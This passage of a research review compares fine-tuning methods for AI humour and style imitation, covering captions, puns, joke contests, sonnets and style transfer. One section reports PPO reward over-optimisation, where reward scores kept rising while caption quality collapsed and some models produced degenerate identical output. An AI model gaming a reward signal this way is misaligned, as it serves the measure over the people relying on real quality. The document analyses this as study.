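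The paper describes $s$ as the standard deviation of a caption's scores, but it is almost certainly the standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.6, the rule as written would require a gap of 2.5 points on a scale that spans only 2. With standard errors, a caption with 821 ratings and one with 85 must differ by about 0.2 points. The rule therefore selects pairs whose order is reliable, though the captions may be fairly close in quality. HumorGen's pairs, by contrast, rested on about three verdicts per joke.

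### The test

Zhang and colleagues kept 91 cartoons out of training. For each, a model wrote ten captions, and a judge compared them with four groups of ten human captions: those ranked 1 to 10, 200 to 209 and 1,000 to 1,009, and ten from the middle of the ranking. Mistral-7B cannot process images, so it used written descriptions of the cartoons.

There were two measures, each with its own judge. For the overall measure, GPT-4 Turbo read a description of the cartoon and chose the funnier group. For the best-pick measure, GPT-4o looked at the cartoon, picked the funniest caption in each group and chose between those two. The results for Mistral-7B on the overall measure, as percentages of comparisons won, were:

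| Version | Top 10 | 200–209 | 1,000–1,009 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 4.95 | 8.79 | 11.54 | 25.82 |
| Best-of-N | 6.59 | 16.48 | 21.43 | 35.71 |
| SFT | 3.85 | 4.40 | 7.14 | 14.29 |
| RLHF (reward model and PPO) | 8.79 | 9.34 | 11.54 | 24.73 |
| DPO | 9.34 | 13.74 | 17.58 | 31.32 |

On the best-pick measure they were:

| Version | Top 10 | 200–209 | 1,000–1,009 | Median |
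|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning (zero-shot) | 1.65 | 1.65 | 3.85 | 12.64 |
| Best-of-N | 1.65 | 2.20 | 3.30 | 10.44 |
| SFT | 0.55 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 8.24 |
| RLHF (reward model and PPO) | 2.20 | 3.30 | 8.24 | 13.19 |
| DPO | 10.44 | 15.93 | 14.29 | 30.22 |

Every percentage is a multiple of 1/182, so the judges probably saw each comparison twice, once in each order. If so, SFT's best captions beat the human top ten in one of 182 judgements, and DPO's did so in 19. DPO's lead over SFT on best pick against the median captions is about four standard errors, which is too large for the choice of cartoons to explain.

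DPO's advantage over the untuned model is less uniform, and is clear only for the best caption in each set of ten. Against the median captions, it is about three standard errors on best pick but less than one on the overall measure. Best-of-N also did better than DPO overall against three of the four human groups.

Zhang and colleagues chose the best run of each training method using the same GPT-based measures, and they don't mention using separate cartoons for that choice, so the results for the trained models are probably somewhat too high. The untuned model also received a long prompt with advice on writing captions, while the DPO and RLHF models received only the description of the cartoon. With that shorter prompt, the untuned model won 17.03% of overall comparisons with the median captions instead of 25.82%, so DPO changed the model more than the table suggests.

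### Why SFT did worse than no training

Zhang and colleagues blame the training examples. They write that these came from the top 1,000 captions for each cartoon, most of which "are not particularly funny", but elsewhere they say the SFT captions were drawn at random from all those available for a cartoon. Either way, the model trained mostly on ordinary captions.

That can't be the whole explanation, because even the median human captions beat the untuned Mistral-7B in 74% of overall comparisons. A model that had learned to write captions that good would have won about half the time against them, but the SFT model won only 14%. It may have picked up the brevity and indirectness of contest entries without the jokes. The untuned model's captions tended to be obvious, like "When your GPS leads you to the wrong galaxy" for aliens in a shopping mall, but that one is at least recognisable as a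 joke.

The experiment also didn't test SFT on top-rated captions only, the control that would isolate the effect of DPO. The chosen captions in the DPO pairs were probably better than the SFT examples. Popular captions have higher averages and smaller standard errors, so they qualify much more easily than ordinary ones as the better half of a pair under the three-standard-error rule. Some of DPO's lead could therefore come from better examples rather than from the contrast with rejected ones.

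The DPO run started from an SFT model that was trained with the short prompt and was no better than the one in the tables. DPO therefore made up for a weak SFT stage and went well beyond it. HumorGen's result bears on a separate question, whether DPO would have added as much to a strong SFT stage.

### Why PPO gained less than best-of-N

Best-of-N and PPO used the same reward model, which ranked about 74% of caption pairs correctly. For best-of-N, the untuned Mistral-7B wrote 50 captions per cartoon and the reward model selected ten. That raised the overall win rate against the median captions by 10 points. PPO used the reward model to change the weights and achieved nothing comparable. Zhang and colleagues recorded what happened during training:

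| PPO iteration | Average reward | Overall win rate against median captions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.006 | 17.03% |
| 10 | 0.026 | 24.73% |
| 20 | 0.019 | 16.48% |
| 30 | 0.131 | 9.89% |
| 40 | 0.136 | 6.04% |
| 50 | 0.259 | 4.95% |

The win rate peaked after ten iterations, which is the version in the main results, and then collapsed while the reward kept rising.

They attribute this to the reward model being reliable only for captions like those in its training data. Best-of-N uses it to score captions from the untuned model, so overrating one leads to a single poor selection. Under PPO, an overrated caption trains the model to write more like it. After repeated updates, the model can end up writing captions whose high scores have little to do with humour. Captions may be especially vulnerable to this because their humour depends so much on exact wording.

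Zhang and colleagues suggest that DPO did better because it learns from a fixed set of human captions and never scores a new one. This is plausible, but DPO can drift too, as it did when Pipano and colleagues trained on summaries for several epochs. Stopping early probably helped here, since the best DPO run ended before one full pass through the pairs. PPO also started from the untuned model, where it worked best, so the comparison between PPO and DPO also reflects their different starting points.

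### Diversity

DPO also made the captions more varied, even though it concentrates probability on preferred answers, which could reduce variety. Zhang and colleagues measured variety with two scores. One counts distinct short word sequences, adjusted for length. The other uses a language model's numerical representations of sentences to estimate how much the captions differ in meaning.

| Source of ten captions | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
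|---|---|---|
| Human top 10 | 0.946 | 0.745 |
| Human median | 0.960 | 0.749 |
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 0.904 | 0.535 |
| Best-of-N | 0.866 | 0.487 |
| SFT | 0.904 | 0.581 |
| RLHF | 0.901 | 0.599 |
| DPO | 0.921 | 0.708 |
| GPT-4o | 0.960 | 0.579 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.953 | 0.681 |

The DPO model's captions were closer in meaning to the human captions than those of any other model tested, including the much larger GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Those two models matched the wording of the human captions more closely than the DPO model did.

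Zhang and colleagues suspect the variety came from the data, because each cartoon had many different chosen captions. But the SFT set also contained many human captions per cartoon, and SFT increased variety only slightly. The contrast with rejected captions may have pushed the model away from its stock jokes. The variety scores don't measure relevance, so captions that have little to do with the cartoon would also count as varied.

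Greater variety probably explains part of the best-pick result. Ten different attempts are more likely to include one good caption than ten versions of the same joke, even if their average quality is no higher. Best-of-N made the captions more alike and did not improve the best pick.

### The judges

All the results for Mistral-7B depend on GPT-4 models as judges. Zhang and colleagues tested these judges, crowd workers and the former cartoon editor on telling top-ten human captions from those ranked around 1,000th. On single pairs, the GPT-4 models were right 60.5% to 67% of the time, about as often as crowd workers. On whole groups, GPT-4 Turbo reached 77.5% in the set-up used for the overall measure, and GPT-4o reached 70.5% in the one used for best pick. Crowd workers scored 56% to 64% on groups, compared with the editor's 94%.

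These tests used only human captions, and the model judges seem to rate captions by other models more highly than people do. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Claude 3 Opus's captions to the human top ten in 54.4% of comparisons. Crowd workers preferred them in 35.4%, and the former editor in 1.6%. The editor found the human captions better phrased and AI writing too wordy.

Nobody ran such a check on the DPO captions. The bias matters less when comparing two versions of Mistral-7B than when comparing a model with people, since both versions may benefit from it. Still, the claim that DPO produced funnier captions than SFT has no direct support from human readers.

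### SFT on the best captions

A master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), comes close to supplying the missing control. Lange fine-tuned the newer Qwen3-4B on only the top 10% of captions for each cartoon, 69,581 in all, then tried to improve this SFT model with GRPO, PPO and DPO. The reward combined a humour score, from a model trained on the contest ratings, with a score for captions that were surprising but relevant to the cartoon.

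None of the three methods made the captions funnier. One round of DPO raised the average humour score only from 0.845 to 0.851, and further rounds undid the gain in the combined reward. PPO's score peaked after 50 steps and fell below its starting point by step 350.

Lange also had 46 people rank three captions for each of 20 cartoons. One caption came from the top 10% of human captions, one from the SFT model and one from a GRPO model. The human caption came first in 66.4% of rankings, SFT's in 18.9% and GRPO's in 14.7%. In direct comparisons, SFT beat GRPO 51.8% of the time, not a significant difference. Twenty cartoons are too few to rule out a modest effect, but there is no sign of a gain from GRPO. The study did not include the DPO model.

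Lange attributes the flat DPO result to SFT on top-rated captions, which had left little room for improvement. This holds only for the humour model's score, which averaged 0.847 for SFT captions and 0.806 for a sample of human captions. Participants preferred the human caption to the SFT one 74.9% of the time, so the captions themselves could still improve. The reward could not guide the model towards captions like the human ones if it already scored them lower.

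At a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$, GRPO left more than 70% of captions identical to those of the SFT model. Ajayi and Mitra used the same rate for DPO in HumorGen, also with LoRA, which adds to the suspicion that their DPO stage barely changed the model. At 100 times that rate, Lange's humour score rose from 0.846 to 1.093, but the captions became useless. Models that collapsed in this way wrote the same text for all 44 validation cartoons, in some cases only the word "sorry". Zhang and colleagues saw a milder form of this drift under PPO.

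However, the thesis does not reproduce the 2024 DPO experiment. Lange built the pairs from the model's own captions and ranked them with the automatic reward, whereas Zhang and colleagues used human captions with human ratings. Neither study ran DPO on human-rated pairs after SFT on the best captions. The thesis does show that good SFT examples don't make a small model competitive with people, and that training with a weak reward model can't close the remaining gap.

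### Newer models against human captions

Large general models were already far ahead of the fine-tuned Mistral-7B in 2024. In best-pick comparisons with the top ten human captions, GPT-4o won 42.9% of the time when given a description of the cartoon and 47.8% when given the image, while the DPO-trained Mistral-7B won 10.4%.

Later work, including *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (2025) and *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), uses the contest to train or test models as judges of captions. *On the Wings of Imagination* (Shang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest win rates for writing captions. Its system, HOMER, relies on prompting and does not fine-tune the model that writes the captions. HOMER describes the scene, lists what is incongruous in it, uses a joke database to help build chains of associations, and then writes a caption. For a cartoon of a meeting with gigantic coffee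 cups, it went from coffee to milk to cows and produced "HR says we can expense a cow now".

When GPT-4o wrote the captions and GPT-5 judged them, HOMER's captions beat human top-ten captions 66.4% of the time. Given only the image, without HOMER's intermediate steps, GPT-4o won 20.2% of the time. With the full system, small models still did much worse than GPT-4o. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen-VL won 24.1% of the time and LLaVA-1.5 won 10.2%.

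The 66.4% win rate does not show that models now write better captions than the contest's best entrants. When Shang and colleagues tested GPT-4o with Zhang and colleagues' earlier prompting method, it won 62.1% of the time, compared with 44.5% on the overall measure in the 2024 evaluation. Much of the apparent progress therefore seems to come from using a new judge and comparing single captions instead of groups. The new judge, GPT-5, ranked pairs of human captions correctly 73.5% of the time and, like the earlier judges, may favour captions by other models. The contest entries are also public, so GPT-4o may have seen some of them in training.

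Twenty people rated HOMER's captions 3.54 out of 5 on average, between "moderately funny" and "funny", and rated those from the earlier prompting method 3.01. They did not rate any human captions. The strongest models used to write captions in the study, GPT-4o and Claude 4, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so the study does not show how human readers would judge current models' captions against the top ten.

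## Puns and jokes written under constraints

A program can sometimes check whether a text is the kind of joke someone asked for, even though it can't judge whether the joke is funny. For example, it can check whether a pun uses two phrases that sound alike, or whether a joke contains two required words. Tasks like these partly avoid the problem of unreliable judges in the HumorGen and New Yorker experiments. But a model can get better at following the rule without getting funnier.

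In 2025, a team in Japan found that DPO after SFT made a small model better at writing puns. The gains were modest on two automatic pun detectors and large when GPT-4o was the judge. The study had no human raters.

### Pairs from the model's own puns

The team worked on juxtaposed puns, which contain both of the similar-sounding phrases, such as *futon ga futton da* ("the futon blew away"). The model had to turn an ordinary sentence into a pun with the same meaning.

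The examples came from a database of about 64,500 human-written puns with funniness ratings. The team kept the 97% with an average rating of at least 2 on a five-point scale, where 2 means "unfunny". GPT-4o mini then paraphrased each pun in ten styles, and the team kept up to three paraphrases per pun that preserved the meaning but changed the wording. In SFT, a Japanese version of Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, learned from 155,779 examples to produce the original pun from a paraphrase.

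Each DPO pair used the human pun for a training prompt as the chosen answer and the SFT model's own attempt as the rejected one. SFT had already used the same human puns, so better examples can't explain a gain from DPO. DPO also trained the model against its own mistakes, whereas both jokes in each of HumorGen's pairs came from larger models.

The study didn't include continued SFT as a control, but more SFT on the same puns would probably not have helped much. The SFT run lasted five epochs, and the team kept the model from the second because it had the lowest loss on held-out examples.

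The ordinary DPO loss can fall while the chosen answer becomes less probable. To discourage this, the team used a variant called APO-zero, which has a separate term for each answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = 1 - \sigma(\beta \Delta_w) + \sigma(\beta \Delta_l).$$

At the team's setting of $\beta = 0.5$, this loss starts at 1. If the log-probability of the chosen pun rises by 2 and that of the rejected pun falls by 3, the loss drops to 0.45. If the chosen pun's log-probability falls by 2 and the rejected pun's falls by 7, the loss drops only to 0.76, although the ordinary DPO loss would be the same in both cases.

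### What the pun detectors measured

One detector was a neural network trained to recognise juxtaposed puns. The other was a rule-based program that works out how a text is pronounced and looks for repeated or similar-sounding parts. In a test on known examples, 93% of the texts the neural detector labelled as puns were puns, and it found 90% of all the puns. The figures for the rule-based detector were 76% and 81%. A model's "pun-ness" is the percentage of its outputs that a detector labels as puns. The team also measured how close each output was in meaning to the prompt, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

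| Source of the puns | Neural detector | Rule-based detector | Similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 7.2% | 0.664 |
| GPT-4o | 27.3% | 19.7% | 0.863 |
| SFT | 75.3% | 50.0% | 0.813 |
| SFT, then DPO | 77.6% | 57.9% | 0.738 |
| Human puns | 90.5% | 82.6% | 0.803 |

The study reports that DPO raised the SFT model's scores by 2.3 percentage points on the neural measure and 7.9 on the rule-based one. SFT accounted for most of the total improvement, having already added 65.5 and 42.8 points to the untuned model's scores. DPO closed 15% of the remaining gap to human puns on the neural measure and 24% on the rule-based one. The test prompts came from roughly 3,000 different puns, so the neural gain is about two standard errors and the rule-based gain about six, which makes the rule-based gain much less likely to be due to chance.

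The detectors are an imperfect test of wordplay. The neural detector labelled 34.9% of the prompts as puns, even though they were meant to be plain paraphrases. Some prompts still contained the words that made the original pun work, so a model could score well by keeping them.

DPO also made the puns less faithful to their prompts. The team suggests that the model learned this from the human puns, which were further in meaning from the prompts than the SFT model's attempts. On the test set, however, the human puns were only 0.01 less similar to the prompts than the SFT model's, while DPO lowered similarity by 0.075. DPO seems to have greatly exaggerated a slight tendency in the preference pairs, as it did with bold headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

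The training settings are also relevant to HumorGen's null result, because they show that a very low learning rate doesn't make DPO useless if there are enough pairs. The Japanese team used LoRA with a DPO learning rate of $10^{-7}$, one-fifth of HumorGen's. But with one pair per training prompt, the run would have lasted about 39,000 steps, roughly 25 times as many as HumorGen's. Even allowing for the fall in the learning rate during the run, each weight could have moved at least twice as far as in HumorGen's.

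### Better puns or funnier ones

GPT-4o compared the DPO model's puns with those from other sources, using 500 examples for each comparison. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a draw. The table gives the percentages of comparisons the DPO model won and lost, and the rest were draws.

| Criterion | Against untuned model | Against SFT | Against human puns |
|---|---|---|---|
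| Quality as a pun | 89.8 to 3.0 | 65.4 to 8.8 | 31.8 to 41.8 |
| Humour | 67.6 to 17.0 | 66.2 to 11.8 | 33.8 to 46.2 |
| Similarity in meaning | 31.2 to 50.4 | 10.6 to 60.8 | 4.4 to 74.8 |

On humour, the DPO model did about as well against the SFT model as against the untuned one. This suggests that SFT taught the model to write puns without making it funnier in GPT-4o's judgement, and that nearly all of the gain in humour came from DPO. The inference is indirect because every reported comparison involves the DPO model. In the detector results, by contrast, DPO added only a little to the gain from SFT.

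In one example, both models received a sentence about eating bean sprouts (*moyashi*) and making a mistake. The SFT model ended its pun with *moyashii*, which isn't a word. The DPO model ended with *mou yaa shitten*, "oh no, a point lost". The second is a better joke, partly because it is real Japanese. Some of the measured gain in humour could come from the DPO model writing fewer puns that end in non-words.

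The team defends using GPT-4o as a judge because it preferred human puns to the DPO model's. That is a weak check, since it doesn't show that GPT-4o can rank two model-written puns as Japanese readers would. The preference pairs also contained no information about funniness, because the human pun was always the chosen one, however low its rating, and the team didn't use the ratings to pair funnier puns with duller ones. The study therefore gives good evidence that DPO helped the model meet the definition of a pun, but only tentative evidence that it made the puns funnier.

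### Other systems with a preference stage

Chen and colleagues had already used DPO for puns in *Are U a Joke Master?* (2024). Their system takes a word with a double meaning and an alternative word, and writes a sentence that plays on both. It learns first from preferences about the structure of a pun and then from preferences about humour. This separates the two goals that the Japanese pairs combined. The system outperformed earlier ones on Chinese and English datasets, but this doesn't show how much the preference stages contributed.

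Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Innovative Thinking, Infinite Humor*, trained a model called LoL to give witty answers to questions. They argue that a joke often depends on a chain of associations and that training only on questions and punchlines leaves out the middle of the chain. They therefore included SFT tasks such as picking the funniest answer, turning a dull answer into a funny one and learning from a dialogue in which one instance of GPT-4o guides another towards a joke.

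The second stage was an online form of DPO that started with existing pairs of funny and unfunny answers. At intervals, the model wrote two new answers to a question, a frozen copy of the SFT model picked the funnier one, and GPT-4o explained the logic of each. The new pairs then joined the training data. This stage also used LoRA, with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-4}$, 400 times HumorGen's.

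Wang and colleagues tested the effect of removing this stage mainly by asking three language models to rate how logically coherent the answers were. The full system scored higher, but these ratings don't measure how funny the answers were. Their tests of humour judgement also allow a comparison. The model had to pick the funnier of two answers, or the funniest of three or four, and the figures show the percentage it got right.

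| Test | Untuned Qwen1.5-32B | SFT | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two options, easy | 68.01 | 94.25 | 96.58 |
| English, two options, hard | 52.57 | 53.10 | 57.45 |
| English, three options | 35.38 | 45.46 | 48.06 |
| English, four options | 28.79 | 32.26 | 35.90 |
| Chinese, two options, easy | 52.71 | 90.34 | 90.95 |
| Chinese, two options, hard | 56.27 | 64.64 | 69.97 |

SFT produced most of the improvement on easy pairs, where one answer was clearly funnier. It barely helped on the hard English pairs, where DPO added more than four points. DPO seems to have improved the model's ability to make some finer distinctions, but the model still performed poorly on close cases.

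The evidence that it also wrote funnier answers is less clear, because the human comparison didn't include the SFT version. Fifteen people compared answers to 200 questions and chose the full LoL system's most often, ahead of those from GPT-4o, the untuned Qwen model and an earlier humour model. LoL is also designed to write several answers and choose the funniest, so some of its advantage may come from selection.

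### The SemEval-2026 competition

People did judge the jokes in Task 1 of SemEval-2026, the competition that supplied HumorGen's prompts. The task is called MWAHAHA, for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". According to SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025) page, the text section covered English, Spanish and Chinese, and each joke had to either include two words that rarely appear together or relate to a given news headline, so that systems couldn't just retrieve an old joke. The organisers supplied no labelled examples. Anyone on the internet could vote on which of two jokes for the same prompt was funnier, and the votes produced an Elo ranking.

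*RAGthoven at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Šuppa, Ondrejová and colleagues, 2026) reports that 275 of the 300 final test prompts in each language gave only a headline, and the other 25 required particular words. The results therefore mostly concern headline jokes, the same kind that HumorGen generated. Jokes also had to stay under 900 characters, or 300 in Chinese.

Thirty-seven teams entered the competition described in *SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026), using methods that included reinforcement learning, fine-tuning and many kinds of prompting. No system clearly beat the organisers' baseline, which gave simple prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general model from 2025, and tied for first place in every part of the competition.

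| System | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, simple prompts | 1081 | 1140 | 1053 |
| RAGthoven | 1045 | 1182 | 1045 |
| lmfaoooo | 1041 | 1091 | 1081 |

RAGthoven's lead of 42 points in Spanish implies that it would beat the baseline 56% of the time, and the organisers treated the two as tied. The system used no fine-tuning. It used separate prompts to plan a joke using example jokes from a collection of 98, write 12 versions, criticise them and choose the best. Šuppa and colleagues thought that writing 12 versions and adding the example jokes helped most, but they based this on their own reading of the outputs.

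Other teams also focused on prompting and selection. Bubus, Soyal and colleagues (2026), in *XplaiNLP at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, based their system on the theory that humour comes from harmless violations of expectations. It scored 1079 in English, two points below the baseline. Arora, Arowolo and Hoblitzell (2026), in *BAHAHA at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, imitated the styles of several comedians and used a small fine-tuned model to rate the candidates. Ajayi and Mitra report HumorGen ratings of around 1140 for headlines from this task, but those ratings aren't comparable with these scores because they came from an LLM judge and a different set of opponents.

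### Choosing among fifty jokes

Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, make the clearest case for selection. They argue that current models can easily write many plausible jokes and that the hard part is knowing which one an audience will like. Their system had two Claude models and GPT-5 write 50 candidates per prompt, starting from lists of associations. It discarded those that broke the rules, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest with a model of human preferences.

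To build that model, they collected 2,543 human comparisons of jokes on a website called Humor Arena. A language model described how the jokes in each pair differed, and grouping those descriptions produced 17 features, such as a clear punchline, exaggeration or dark humour. For a new pair, a language model estimates which joke has more of each feature, and a simple regression trained on people's choices predicts the winner. The team used the comparisons only to train the selector, though they could also have served as DPO pairs.

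They tested this method on three datasets and compared it with scoring each joke separately and with asking a language model which joke was better. The figures are percentages of human choices predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Simple LLM judge | Separate scores | Pairwise features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit jokes | 41 | 63 | 83 |
| Paid raters | 32 | 58 | 64 |
| Humor Arena | 37 | 45 | 77 |

The simple judge did worse than guessing on all three, which is suspicious and makes it an unconvincing baseline. If it gave a verdict on every pair, reversing its choices would have been right 68% of the time for the paid raters, better than the trained model. Unclear answers may have been counted as errors.

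The selector also lost accuracy with new audiences. After training on Humor Arena, it predicted 61% of the choices in each of the other two datasets. Tikhonov and Ivanov couldn't use votes from the competition's trial phase, so they relied on the Humor Arena preferences for the final, including for the Spanish and Chinese jokes.

The competition results don't establish that selection is the main limit on joke quality. In English, lmfaoooo was in the top group, but its rating implies that the simple baseline would beat it 56% of the time. Its selector may have been too weak, or its candidates may have been no better than Gemini's single attempts. A direct test would have people compare the selected joke with a random one from the same 50 and with the one that human readers liked best.

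Selection has a clearer advantage where a program can check the rule. The Japanese SFT model's puns passed the rule-based detector half the time. If two attempts at a prompt were independent, at least one would pass 75% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a single attempt after DPO. The true figure would be lower because some prompts are harder than others, but the two results would need a correlation of almost 0.7 to cancel the advantage. A developer who only wants more outputs to count as puns could therefore generate two and filter them, though this takes extra computation for every request. Choosing the funnier of two puns that both pass would still require a judge or preference data about humour itself.

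## Shakespearean sonnets and the style of a single author

Training a model to imitate a particular writer has an advantage over training it to be funny, because the writer's own texts are good examples by definition and a program can estimate how closely a new text resembles them. This gives SFT reliable material to learn from. It is less clear what rejected texts would add, and experimental results differ. DPO barely changed a small model's sonnets, while DPO and related methods often raised the style scores of rewritten prose but usually made it less faithful to the original meaning.

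### Continuing a sonnet

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. The model received the first three lines of a sonnet and wrote the other eleven. They trained it on 131 sonnets, or roughly 15,000 words, and used another 12 to compare versions of the model.

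Each DPO pair used Shakespeare's own eleven lines as the chosen answer and one of the model's attempts as the rejected one. Feng and Yang built the pairs in three ways. The first reused the sonnets from SFT. The second used half the sonnets for SFT and the other half for DPO. The third kept that split but used five rejected attempts per sonnet instead of one. The scores below measure overlap with Shakespeare's text on a scale of 0 to 100, and the SFT column is the DPO score minus the reported gain.

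| Source of the pairs | Pairs | After SFT | Best after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sonnets as SFT | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| The other half of the sonnets | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| The other half, five attempts each | 325 | 41.46 | 41.46 | 0 |

The second row has the largest gain, but it started from a lower score because its SFT stage used only half the sonnets. DPO on the remaining half raised the score to 41.74, almost exactly what SFT alone achieved with all 131. The rejected attempts therefore seem to have added nothing beyond what the extra sonnets contributed. The first row is a cleaner test because DPO introduced no new good text, and the gain there was only 0.19.

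Both gains are small compared with the random variation in the model's output. When Feng and Yang ran an SFT model with 20 random seeds, its scores ranged from 41.20 to 42.42, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If the DPO scores are also averages over 20 seeds, the gains amount to about two and three standard errors. But that calculation ignores how much the scores might change with a different set of 12 sonnets, and Feng and Yang used the same 12 to pick the best of eight epochs. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1.5, which makes a model's word choices more random, improved the SFT model's score by 0.57, twice DPO's larger gain.

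The score itself, chrF, is a poor measure of verse. It compares short sequences of characters, usually of one to six characters, in the model's text and the original. If $P$ is the average share of the model's sequences that also occur in Shakespeare's lines, and $R$ is the average share of Shakespeare's that occur in the model's, then in its usual form

$$\text{chrF} = 100 \times \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

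Suppose Shakespeare wrote "my heart". Ignoring spaces, "thy heart" contains four of the five three-character sequences in his phrase, while "my breast" contains none, although it would fit the line equally well. A good continuation that differs from Shakespeare's could easily score no better than a clumsy one.

Shakespeare's text was the target in SFT, the chosen answer in DPO and the reference for the evaluation. SFT directly raises the probability of Shakespeare's lines, and chrF measures overlap with them. DPO could have made the poems more coherent or improved their rhymes without much effect on the score. The study gives no reason to expect a large benefit from DPO at this scale, but it provides little evidence about whether the poems got better.

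Feng and Yang attribute the failure with 325 pairs to repeated training on the same 65 prompts. The choice of rejected attempts may also have mattered. The first two versions used the attempt with the lowest chrF, while the third used the "top five". If those were the five highest-scoring attempts, they were closer to Shakespeare's text and so gave a weaker contrast.

It is hard to tell how close the attempts were to the originals. Feng and Yang kept only attempts with a chrF between 60 and 90, yet their models averaged about 42 on new sonnets. To yield 325 pairs, all 65 prompts in the second half must have produced five acceptable attempts each, so the filter probably calculated chrF differently from the evaluation. The paper's formula for DPO also omits the reference model, which may be a simplification or may mean that nothing kept the model close to its SFT version.

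### Fine-tuning on an author's books

SFT alone can achieve much more with a larger model and more text. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared AI imitations of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, with imitations by 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. Each writer received 20 excerpts by the author, a description of their style and a detailed outline, and wrote up to 450 words.

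In the first part of the study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the writers. In the second, the team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from the description. They left the original excerpts on which the writing tasks were based out of the training data. They did no preference training after this, although OpenAI had already given GPT-4o general preference training.

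The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers recruited through the website Prolific judged pairs of excerpts without knowing their source. The writers never judged their own work. To judge style, both groups compared the two imitations with the author's original excerpt and chose the closer one. To judge quality, they chose the better written imitation without seeing the original.

| Question | Readers | Odds ratio, prompting | AI win rate | Odds ratio, fine-tuning | AI win rate |
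|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Trained writers | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| Style | General readers | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Quality | Trained writers | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| Quality | General readers | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic than the win rates because they divide the odds of choosing the AI text by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds of winning. A win rate of 74% means odds of nearly 2.9 to 1 and an odds ratio a little over 8. The paper reports the win rates for fine-tuning, and those for prompting can be calculated from the odds ratios by the same rule.

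Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference on both questions. The two halves of the table involve different sets of authors and models, but fine-tuning also raised the AI win rate when each author was considered separately, for 29 of the 30 authors on style and 24 on quality. The median gains were 34 and 13 percentage points, respectively.

The human writers were at a disadvantage because each worked from 20 excerpts, while the fine-tuned model had learned from everything the author had published. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, so the second half of the study used only 30 AI texts. The trained writers' preference for the AI on quality is also fairly uncertain. The 95% interval for their odds ratio is 1.16 to 3.02, equivalent to win rates between 52% and 63%.

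The result still matters for DPO because SFT on good examples of one person's prose was enough to displace the model's habits, including clichés, without any pairs marking those habits as bad. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of those from fine-tuned models. Among trained writers, the number of clichés explained 16.4% of the link between looking like AI and losing the comparison. After fine-tuning, it explained a statistically insignificant 1.3%.

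The amount of training text helps to explain the difference from the sonnet study. Judging by their cost, the fine-tuning runs used about 1 million to 11 million tokens per author, far more than 131 sonnets could provide. Within that range, Chakrabarty and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of text and readers' preferences.

### Rewriting a text in another person's style

The evidence for preference training is stronger in work on authorship style transfer, where a model must rewrite a text as another person would have written it, without changing its meaning. Nobody has examples of, say, Jane Austen rewriting Mark Twain, so researchers have to create the training data.

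*Authorship Style Transfer with Policy Optimization* (Liu, Agarwal and May, 2024) used GPT-3.5 to turn texts into neutral paraphrases, then used SFT to train Llama-2-7B to restore the originals. The trained model produced its own rewrites, and a second model scored them for similarity to the target style. Those scores supplied the preferences for DPO and for CPO, a related method that drops the reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen answer.

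The team tried this on Reddit users and on English essays by students with 11 native languages, aiming, for example, to make an Arabic speaker's essay look as if a Chinese speaker had written it. Neither task is literary, but two later studies used similar methods on fiction. Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, retrained the system with newer models and books from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older texts. Zhu (2026), in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue*, trained a small model to rewrite plain Chinese sentences in the voices of eight fictional characters.

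The table gives the scores before and after preference training. Higher is better in every column, but the measures differ, so only the changes within a row are meaningful.

| Target style | Method | Style after SFT | Style after preferences | Meaning after SFT | Meaning after preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit users | DPO | 0.137 | 0.164 | 0.754 | 0.733 |
| Students' essays | DPO | 0.286 | 0.490 | 0.917 | 0.915 |
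| Students' essays | CPO | 0.286 | 0.655 | 0.917 | 0.897 |
| Gutenberg authors, main measures | DPO | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gutenberg authors, alternative measures | DPO | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Fictional characters | DPO | 0.656 | 0.730 | 0.897 | 0.878 |

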